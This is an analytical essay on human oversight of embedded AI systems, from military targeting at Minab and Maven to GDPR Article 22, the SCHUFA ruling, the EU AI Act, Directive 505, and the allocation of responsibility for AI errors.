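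The parties also disagree about the site. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school itself was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Even if the base was active, that would not explain why the missiles were aimed at the school.

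### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

Much of this account, including the 2019 note, the staff's expectations of Maven and the missing civilian-harm review, depends on anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Outsiders can check the commercial satellite images. Common Dreams also reports that an independent weapons inspector identified fragments from the site as apparent remains of Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have. Palantir and Cooper spoke on the record, but both have an interest in who gets blamed.

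The inquiry began in March. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Bloomberg then reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the findings until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing.

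The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter and podcast about Palantir. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the inquiry as unfinished.

### Several reviews of one record

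Each reviewer could have done their job properly and still approved the school as a target. In a simplified version of the process, an analyst confirms that the database lists an IRGC facility at the coordinates. An imagery specialist sees buildings there in an old photograph. A lawyer concludes that an IRGC facility is a lawful target, and a commander concludes that attacking the IRGC's navy serves the plan. The launch crew then checks that the coordinates match the order.

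This is an illustration, since the inquiry's reconstruction is not public. In it, everyone approves the target without asking whether the IRGC still uses the building. The reviews are not independent because they all rely on the same entry, as if two officers had consulted the same faulty sensor record. Adding another lawyer who read that entry would not help.

The usual procedure that Albergotti describes has a related weakness. A reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. But a reviewer with outdated information has little reason to request this, because they are unlikely to suspect a change until they have compared old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

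Nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for checking the age of the record. Some Centcom staff thought Maven would do it, while Palantir considered the quality of the intelligence the government's job. The 2019 analyst may have assumed that somebody would pass the note on, and the lawyers may have assumed that the database was current, though no published account confirms either. A screen that merges 150 sources can encourage such assumptions, because a user might reasonably expect it to show when sources contradict each other.

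### Which missing step would have stopped the error

The most direct remedy would have been to put the 2019 note about a new wall into the main database. But the note could still have sat beside the old classification for seven years, and a hurried planner might have ignored it. To stop the strike, the note would have had to block the target until someone resolved it.

An expiry date on classifications looks stronger, because it does not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. Software could exclude a fixed target from its recommendations if nobody had confirmed the target's use within the past year. If comparing old and new images takes 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 333 hours, or about seven people working around the clock for 48 hours. That would be a heavy load in the last two days before a war, but an intelligence service with thousands of staff could easily spread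 it over years.

The person renewing a classification would also have to ask about each building. Cooper says the IRGC still used the compound, so someone who confirmed only that might have renewed the entry for the whole area, including the school.

The civilian harm team could have supplied information from outside the target database. A map of the surrounding civilians, or even an internet search, should have turned up a school that had operated openly for years. But Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about Minab. Officials told Allam that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced total civilian harm over the past year, but that claim doesn't address this strike specifically.

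Extra time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at something other than the database entry. The expiry rule is therefore the best candidate, as long as renewal requires a recent image and a decision about each building.

Such a rule is easier to design after the strike, when everyone knows which of more than 1,000 targets was wrong. It would also have delayed strikes on valid targets, and planners who wanted to hit Iran before it could respond would have objected. That objection is weaker for Minab than for a mobile missile launcher, because a naval compound would still have been there the next day.

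### The checks Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Sankar described them to CBS as AI that double-checks work "outside the process that we own". Neither gave figures for how many errors the functions find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms.

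Their value depends on which data they can read. If they compare a classification with recent images or with analysts' notes in other systems, they give reviewers a source that the Minab reviewers seem to have lacked. If they read only the main database, they can find two entries that contradict each other, but they will miss an entry that has been wrong for years if no other entry contradicts it.

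The new functions also make the staff's expectation of Maven partly correct, which could lead people to rely on it more. Centcom could test this by planting outdated classifications in an isolated copy of the system and counting how many the software catches and how many the reviewers catch.

### Maven's earlier use in Syria and Somalia

Shabibi (2026) found no evidence from Maven's early years to support advocates' claim that AI targeting makes strikes more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. The article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is a version of the Airwars investigation for The Intercept.

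In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers on their way home and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, whose claim the US military later rejected. Unlike the Minab record, the detection was current and accurate, but it did not establish that the people in the vehicle were enemies.

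Maven reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces there in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. Civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, according to figures relayed in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

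The US also changed its policy in Somalia during the same period by designating part of the country an "area of active hostilities", loosening its targeting rules, letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and using more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the deaths per strike or both, even without Maven.

The numbers are also small. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19 deaths. One or two strikes that killed many civilians could explain that difference. The military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes made with and without it.

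## What the law accepts as human review

The usual US targeting procedure includes several human reviews, but at Minab nobody seems to have checked what the building was. Whether that kind of review satisfies the law depends on which law applies. Some rules protect people from decisions that a machine makes alone. Others regulate the design and use of the system, or make staff accountable for how they use its outputs.

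### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review can happen after the decision, at the request of the person affected. That helps because they may have information the system lacked, for example that a debt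 in the file belongs to somebody else.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee has to click "confirm" before a refusal goes out, the organisation can argue that the article doesn't apply at all. This gives the organisation a reason to put someone at the end of the process, even if that person never changes anything. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, insists that human input must be "meaningful". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote this guidance in *Humanwashing* and complain that academic papers, suppliers and working systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

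### The credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

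Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA has no duty to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender can't explain it because SCHUFA never disclosed it to the lender.

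The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice, in which a low score almost always leads to a refusal. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the key passage, in which the Court asks whether the score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit". SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law that might have provided one.

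The ruling matters for nominal review because the court considered what usually followed from the score, not only the lender's formal role. However, it didn't examine how any loan officer worked or set a numerical threshold for "strongly". If a lender refuses 95 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, its officers may be copying the score, or they may have read every file and found 95 bad risks. We can't tell which from the refusal rate. It would be more useful to know whether the officers had information that the score left out, and what they did when that information supported a different decision.

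The rule could still change. The European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### A ranking that changes all day

OQ had one score, one application and one refusal. An embedded system rarely produces anything so tidy.

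In a hypothetical example, a city housing office has 2,000 families on its waiting list. Software re-ranks them every 15 minutes as new information arrives about incomes, evictions and illness. Each morning a caseworker opens the top ten files, phones the families and decides who gets a flat. Over a month, 60 different families reach the top ten. She offers flats to 25 and turns down 35.

An auditor who pulled those 60 files would find an excellent reviewer, who disagreed with the software more often than she agreed with it. But nobody opened the files of the other 1,940 families, 97% of the list. She can't be said to have reviewed those families, because the ten files on her screen don't show who is missing. Leaving out the sick child at number 340 is an omission error, which she can't catch however carefully she reads the top ten.

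It is harder to say whether Article 22 protects that child's family. The office would argue that it has not decided anything about them, because they are still on the list and may rise tomorrow, and a person makes every offer. The family would reply that their rank determines whether a person ever considers them. The SCHUFA judgment helps the family, since a low rank that almost always means no flat looks very much like a score with a determining role.

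The comparison is imperfect because the Wiesbaden court was worried about two organisations, one that knew the logic and another that took the decision. Here the same office does the ranking and makes the offers, so it would not know the logic only if a software vendor kept the model secret. The family also has no letter of refusal to contest, and may not know that a ranking exists.

It isn't clear when the decision happens, either. The software produces 192,000 rankings a day (2,000 families, 96 times each), and nobody could run an appeals process for each of them. If only the offers count as decisions, 1,940 families have nothing to appeal. A workable compromise would be to store the list the caseworker opens each morning and treat it as the decision. The office could then write to families who have stayed below the cut-off for, say, six months to tell them how to get a person to look at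 their file. The SCHUFA judgment neither requires this reading nor rules it out.

The caseworker could also open five randomly chosen files from below the cut-off every working day, or about 100 a month. If she found no mistakes in a month, the error rate could still be up to 3% by the rule of three, or about 58 of the 1,940 families. So the sample is a useful check on the ranking, but it isn't a review of each family's case.

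### What the EU AI Act requires of the overseer

The EU AI Act fits embedded systems better because its oversight rules for "high-risk" systems apply to the whole system and don't require anyone to identify when a decision is made. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices can also qualify.

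Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, sets out what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
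- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

All of these are abilities, and Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so someone on the loop can satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, even though a false match in these areas can get someone arrested or deported. The article doesn't require the two people to use separate evidence, so two officers who each look at the same blurred photograph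 would seem to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

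A regulator might read "necessary support" in Article 26 as including enough time, in which case a queue where four reviewers do the work of ten would break the rule. But neither article sets a maximum workload, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The Act's treatment of automation bias seems weak. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but people who are aware of it can still be misled. Planted errors lowered the scores of even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. The deployer's managers are often best placed to reduce the bias, because they decide how many alerts one nurse handles and whether anyone checks how often she catches errors. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric.

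If the housing office's ranking counts as high-risk, having the caseworker review only the top ten would probably not satisfy Article 14, because she can override only the outputs she sees. Monitoring for anomalies should also include checking files further down the list. A random sample would be the obvious way to do this, though the Act doesn't prescribe a method or a number of files. For many high-risk uses, Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when a system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. Since assistance is enough, the office would have to tell families about the ranking, including those at the bottom of the list, even if a caseworker makes the decisions.

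For a sepsis alarm on a ward, the hardest requirement to meet may be the "safe state", because although the alarm is easy to switch off, the ward is then safe only if the nurses can still spot sepsis without it.

### Later deadlines, older systems and the military

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The lawmakers explained that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

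The same law softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 separately requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

The Act makes a much larger concession for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital that installs a high-risk sepsis alarm in 2027 could therefore run it for many years without the Act's oversight duties, provided the design doesn't change significantly.

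It is hard to say what counts as the same design in an embedded system. The hospital may retrain the alarm on its own patients every year, change the threshold and connect a new laboratory feed. Each change can alter which patients the system flags, yet the vendor could honestly say the design hasn't changed. The Act is a safety law, but it would also give organisations that want to avoid it a reason to put off improvements.

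The Act mostly does not cover armed forces, because it excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", a clause quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. A European army could therefore run the threat map without any of the safeguards in Article 14. If the police used the same map to direct patrols, it would no longer serve exclusively military purposes, but the article points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

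### Directive 505 and the US intelligence agencies

The American intelligence agencies have their own rule on AI, Intelligence Community Directive 505. Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, in her last days as Director of National Intelligence. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a later version, with a "technical" amendment that reflects three executive orders of 20 January 2025, including the one that ended federal diversity programmes. It still contains the duties on human review.

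The directive makes staff "responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they derive from AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each system they work with and be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its recommendations and findings "when appropriate". People who receive intelligence data must be told, for instance by a watermark, if AI produced or substantially influenced it. An agency can omit this notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.

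An analyst can have the power to reject a finding without having a duty to look at it. Suppose an agency's software sorts 3,000 incoming messages and an analyst reads the top 50. If she can search the rest and change the order, the agency has arguably given her everything this clause requires. She is still accountable for the analysis, including any errors caused by messages she didn't read. Even the power to reject may be of little use on the threat map, which keeps overwriting its entries.

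The directive's duties that cover the system as a whole suit embedded AI better. Each agency must be able to audit its AI for performance and compliance, must do so periodically, and must let its own staff review and verify the results. It must test for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals of its choosing. It must record its models in a central registry and have a process for dealing with inaccurate or unexpected outputs. It must also give at least 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. If one agency's model feeds another's threat map, this notice could keep a planned change from disrupting the map without warning.

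How strict all this is depends largely on the agencies. The directive sets no fixed interval for audits, and each agency audits itself. Agencies must also follow minimum risk management practices from an October 2024 national security memorandum and framework, but they may issue waivers. They have to report each waiver within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to the civil liberties officer. These reports create a record of exceptions, but neither official has to approve a waiver before it takes effect.

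The directive doesn't apply to the testing of AI products that an agency is thinking of buying, or to software that a parent department supplies, provided the agency doesn't use it for intelligence or host it on intelligence networks. Free public AI is exempt from everything except the risk management framework if the agency uses it unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as the public. Read literally, this exemption means the notice rule doesn't cover an analyst who asks a free chatbot about a country's grain harvest, even if the answer shapes her assessment. The intelligence community's general standards for analysis would still apply to her work.

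The directive may not apply to the officers who put the Minab school on a target list. It binds the intelligence community, and Central Command is a military headquarters, although intelligence agencies supply it with data. Rules for autonomous weapons might not fill that gap. A rule that defines such weapons by their ability to select and attack targets without a further human decision does not cover software that only recommends targets for people to approve, even if those people have only seconds to review each target or no information except what the software shows them.

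### Checking whether oversight works

A regulator enforcing Article 14 has to decide what to look for. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explores tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective.

The two ends of that range can lead to opposite results. An inspector with a checklist would probably have passed the doctors in the simulated inbox, because they were qualified, could see each patient's message and could edit any draft, but would probably have failed them after planting errors and counting how many they missed.

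A legal requirement for effective oversight seems to call for the experiment. But the experiment is expensive, and its result holds only for one version of the system and one workload. The inspector would also need a pass mark, which Article 14 doesn't set. One modest standard would be to compare the errors in the final decisions with and without the reviewer. If there is no difference, the organisation can hardly claim that the review reduces the risk.

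### Green's objection, and "humanwashing"

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green makes the more basic criticism that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). He argues that there is no empirical evidence that they do, and that the policies let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid answering for the damage by pointing to the official who supervises it.

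The experiments on reviewers support much of Green's objection, but not its strongest version, because the reviewers caught some errors. The objection applies most strongly to laws that assume oversight will work and never require anyone to measure whether it does.

A defender of Article 22 could also say that human review has purposes besides catching errors. It gives someone who has lost a benefit or a loan a person to talk to, who can hear new facts and change the outcome. That is valuable even if the same official would be bad at spotting mistakes in a queue of 500 files. But it only helps people who know a decision has been made about them, and the family at number 340 in the queue doesn't know.

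Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. They say the image of a loop suits the remote control of machines, where a sensor reports to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can join that circuit. They argue that decision systems mostly lack this return path, because information comes in from many sources and the outcome isn't routinely sent back to those sources.

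They also point out that the phrase conflates being informed with being in control. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" about a project doesn't normally expect you to do anything.

As a remedy, they propose asking whether the person takes part while the system is learning or while it is making decisions. If it is while the system is making decisions, they ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, they say the person's involvement is probably humanwashing.

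These are good questions, but parts of the argument go too far. Embedded systems can have a return path. The invented threat map has one when it takes in its own morning summary, although this loop gives nobody control. The GDPR also lets people ask for their personal data in any case, and ties only the additional right to learn about the system's logic to automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues describe the right of access too narrowly when they write that it applies only to solely automated decisions. The SCHUFA judgment also makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to somebody who nearly always follows the score.

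Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination fell short of that standard when the AI was better than the people, and exceeded it when the AI was not. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This doesn't follow, because the combination can fall further behind an improving AI and still make fewer mistakes than before.

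The "humanwashing" criticism only partly applies to Article 14. The article never uses the phrase "human in the loop", and it is fairly specific about what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't require them to show how often they have done it. An organisation could voluntarily publish how many outputs its reviewers saw, how many they changed and how many errors they missed. The housing office would then have to report that its caseworker changed 35 of 60 outcomes and that 1,940 families had no reviewer.

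## Who answers for an output once someone acts on it

If software wrongly places a family 340th on a waiting list and the family loses its home in the meantime, someone should answer for the ranking even though nobody reviewed it. People often say that somebody must "own" an output, but they use the word to mean several things.

### What it means to own an output

Owning an output can mean a duty to check it before anyone relies on it, a duty to explain it afterwards, blame, or legal liability. *Where Accountability Lives* describes the duty to explain with a definition by the scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences.

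Blame is the moral judgment that someone should have acted differently. Legal liability means the law makes someone pay or accept another penalty, and it doesn't always require blame. For example, an employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay for an employee's mistake.

The same person doesn't always carry all four. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities an AI had invented. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he admitted that he had failed in his duty to check it and took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two lawyers.

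### What each person in the chain could know and change

Suppose a convoy takes another road because of the false air defence battery on the invented threat map, and drives into an ambush. The battery appeared on the map because somebody had entered one sensor picture twice. Five parties handled the information before the ambush.

| Party | What it could know | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
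| The unit that keeps the sensor data | That both sightings came from one picture | The duplicate entry |
| The supplier of the platform | How the platform merges sightings, and how often it erred in tests | The merging rule, for every customer |
| The headquarters office that runs the platform | Which programs read the map, and how few people check it | The link to the route planner, and the evidence a new battery requires |
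| The officer who releases the morning summary | The sources of the entry, given time to open them | The summary, but not the route already sent |
| The convoy commander | The state of the road and what is visible from it | Whether to take the detour |

The convoy commander made the final decision but knew the least about the battery. The data keeper could have deleted the duplicate in a minute, but may not have known that a route planner relied on it. The headquarters office couldn't see inside the model, but it decided to connect the map to the route planner and could have required two separate pictures before any convoy changed roads.

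### Making the person who acts responsible

The simplest rule is that whoever acts on an output answers for the result. Investigators can usually find out who acted, and the rule gives that person a reason to check the output first. Directive 505 follows this rule by making intelligence staff accountable for the outcomes they derive from AI.

Courts apply a similar rule to people who file documents citing cases that an AI invented. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves.

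In a New York trademark case, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with invented cases, one of them in reply to the judge's questions about the first brief. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later made the lawyer pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI, but she wrote that he would have broken the rules by submitting cases he hadn't read even if she had fully believed his explanation.

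The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it over similar errors. The court said a "cursory" check of its own case database would have revealed many of them, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026).

Holding these lawyers responsible seems fair because they could have looked up each case, had a professional duty to do so, and could have decided not to file. The convoy commander, however, has no database in which to look up the battery.

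The rule is also less convincing when someone's name goes on a product automatically. In another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court sanctioned him for abandoning duties he could not delegate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026). An embedded system that releases summaries under a duty officer's name works in much the same way, except that the employer set it up and the officer may have had no choice.

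A rule that assigns responsibility only when someone acts on an output doesn't cover errors of omission. If a ward alarm never flags a deteriorating patient, there is no output to act on, so the patient's family has nobody to hold responsible under that rule.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who acts on an output can also be blamed for other people's decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, blaming the nearest human operator can protect the technology, even if that person had little control over it.

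One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and many early headlines blamed human error.

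The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. A pipe that helped to start the accident had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, and one of those tests left closed some valves that the emergency system needed open.

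Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the accident worse. The main objection to the idea is that it can excuse people who were careless. Almost every accident has some background cause, such as a bad screen or a tight budget, so a negligent operator can almost always point to one. Elish's examples are famous accidents, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

The lawyer who cited 14 invented cases was not a crumple zone, because he could have checked them and repeatedly didn't, whereas the reactor operators were misled by their instruments. To tell the two situations apart, an investigator has to establish what the person could have known and done at the time, which is harder than finding out who acted.

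### When nobody had enough control

If responsibility depends on knowledge and control, the convoy commander bears little of it. But perhaps nobody else had enough knowledge or control to be responsible either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises Matthias's argument that it becomes difficult to hold them responsible when a machine acts in ways they could not foresee or control. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) explains that the operator can't fully predict the machine either, and the machine can't bear responsibility itself. On Matthias's view, society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

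The best reply is that people choose to use unpredictable machines. If someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin, other people will hold them to account for relying on it. The headquarters could not have predicted this particular false battery, but it knew the platform would sometimes be wrong and still let it reroute convoys.

A defender of Matthias could answer that people can be blamed for choosing to introduce a system only when the choice was a bad one. If a hospital tests an alarm thoroughly, introduces it because it saves lives, and still harms a patient through an error nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame.

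But even when nobody is to blame, the patient can still receive an explanation or compensation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that splits the responsibility gap into four. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent it. Society can respond to these gaps without banning the systems or resigning itself to the harm. A hospital can keep records that explain an alert and give someone the power to stop the alarm, and a law can require compensation without proof of fault.

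### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that a system should meet if people are to stay in control of it and responsible for what it does. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The second, tracing, requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system.

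Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different. For example, a military system tracks whether children are present at a target if it would report children when they are there and not when they aren't. The database entry for the school in Minab failed this test because it would have listed a military facility no matter how many children were inside.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) requires that the responsible person understood the system and could influence it, so writing a manager's name on a form is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Knowledge and power can end up with different people. At Minab, the lawyers and commanders who could have stopped the strike may never have seen the analyst's 2019 note.

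One objection to the tracking condition is that people's reasons conflict. A hospital manager may want fewer false alarms while a patient wants any warning that could save his life, and the condition doesn't settle whose reasons the alarm should respond to. Veluwenkamp (2022) also sees an ambiguity in current accounts of this kind of control and tries to resolve it in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. In addition, no system tracks the facts perfectly. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven accept that someone may have to set a minimum level of reliability, so a system could meet both conditions and still kill someone through an error that level allows.

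Even so, the conditions suit embedded systems better than requiring someone to approve every output. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives the example of a group of drones whose operators should control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally important classification, but not every movement. Officers at the headquarters could similarly decide what counts as a battery and what may happen to a convoy because of one, without approving all 288 daily versions of the map.

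### Making the organisation responsible

Another position is that an organisation answers for its systems' outputs, regardless of which employee acted on them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable because its website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

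Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose AI agent proposes which borrowers' accounts to freeze or send to debt collectors. A human reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. They argue that the reviewer's approval doesn't transfer the lender's accountability to the reviewer, and that if the reviewer approves almost everything, this is evidence of badly designed oversight.

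Darapaneni and colleagues' example also includes an error that the reviewer could hardly have caught, because each proposal would look plausible to someone reviewing one account at a time. The agent infers borrowers' sex from their names and proposes harsh action more often for those it classifies as women. In a simulated log, the difference was 6 percentage points among borrowers with equal risk. They planted this bias to show that an audit could detect it, which the lender can do by comparing thousands of accounts.

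They present this as their own position and note that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its proposals.

If only the organisation is responsible, a fine may come out of its budget without affecting anyone in particular. In a public agency, taxpayers pay it. An employee who ignored a clear warning may face no consequences, and the manager who cut the number of reviewers may already have moved to another job. The organisation can deal with this by holding its staff to account separately. The borrower can still complain to the organisation without having to work out which employee made the mistake.

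### What the supplier should answer for

The supplier may know more than anyone else about how often a system fails, and can fix it for every customer at once. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI legal research systems that look up real sources before they answer. Lawyers who use these systems can check each citation, but they depend on the supplier to lower the rate.

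*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes strict liability for the people who configure an AI agent, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A company could then not use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent errors, but it could also discourage them from offering a system that prevents more harm than it causes. The person who configured the system may also work for the hospital rather than the supplier.

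Suppliers can fairly reply that they don't see everything their customers do. The supplier of the threat map may not know that the headquarters connected it to a route planner. Palantir made a similar argument about Minab when it said it was not responsible for the data in Maven. This is a good defence against blame for a wrong record, but it is weaker if the supplier knew users expected its software to catch such records.

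*No One to Blame* (2026), a framework based on interviews, describes how companies use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to shift accountability to other organisations, to users or to the AI itself. One AI engineer in the study said it was difficult to identify anyone who was accountable.

A seller can also take some responsibility without a court ruling. In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that it had used AI to prepare and that contained invented references. The refund went to the buyer and would not have compensated anyone harmed by a decision based on the report.

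In all of these cases, it was easy to find someone to hold responsible. The lawyers signed their briefs, Air Canada ran its own website, and Deloitte sold the report under its name. Somebody had also asked for each output.

### An alert that nobody reviewed

An embedded alert is a harder case. Suppose a hospital runs software that predicts which patients' blood potassium will become dangerously high. Either too much or too little potassium can stop the heart. One patient's level was high yesterday, but treatment has since brought it too low, so he is now receiving potassium through a drip.

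Overnight, the supplier installs an update that changes how the software handles late laboratory results. Yesterday's high result arrives late, and the software treats it as new. At 04:10 the nurse gets an alert that the patient's potassium is rising. A hospital standing order lets nurses stop the drip after such an alert without calling a doctor. She stops it, his potassium falls further, and he develops a dangerous heart rhythm.

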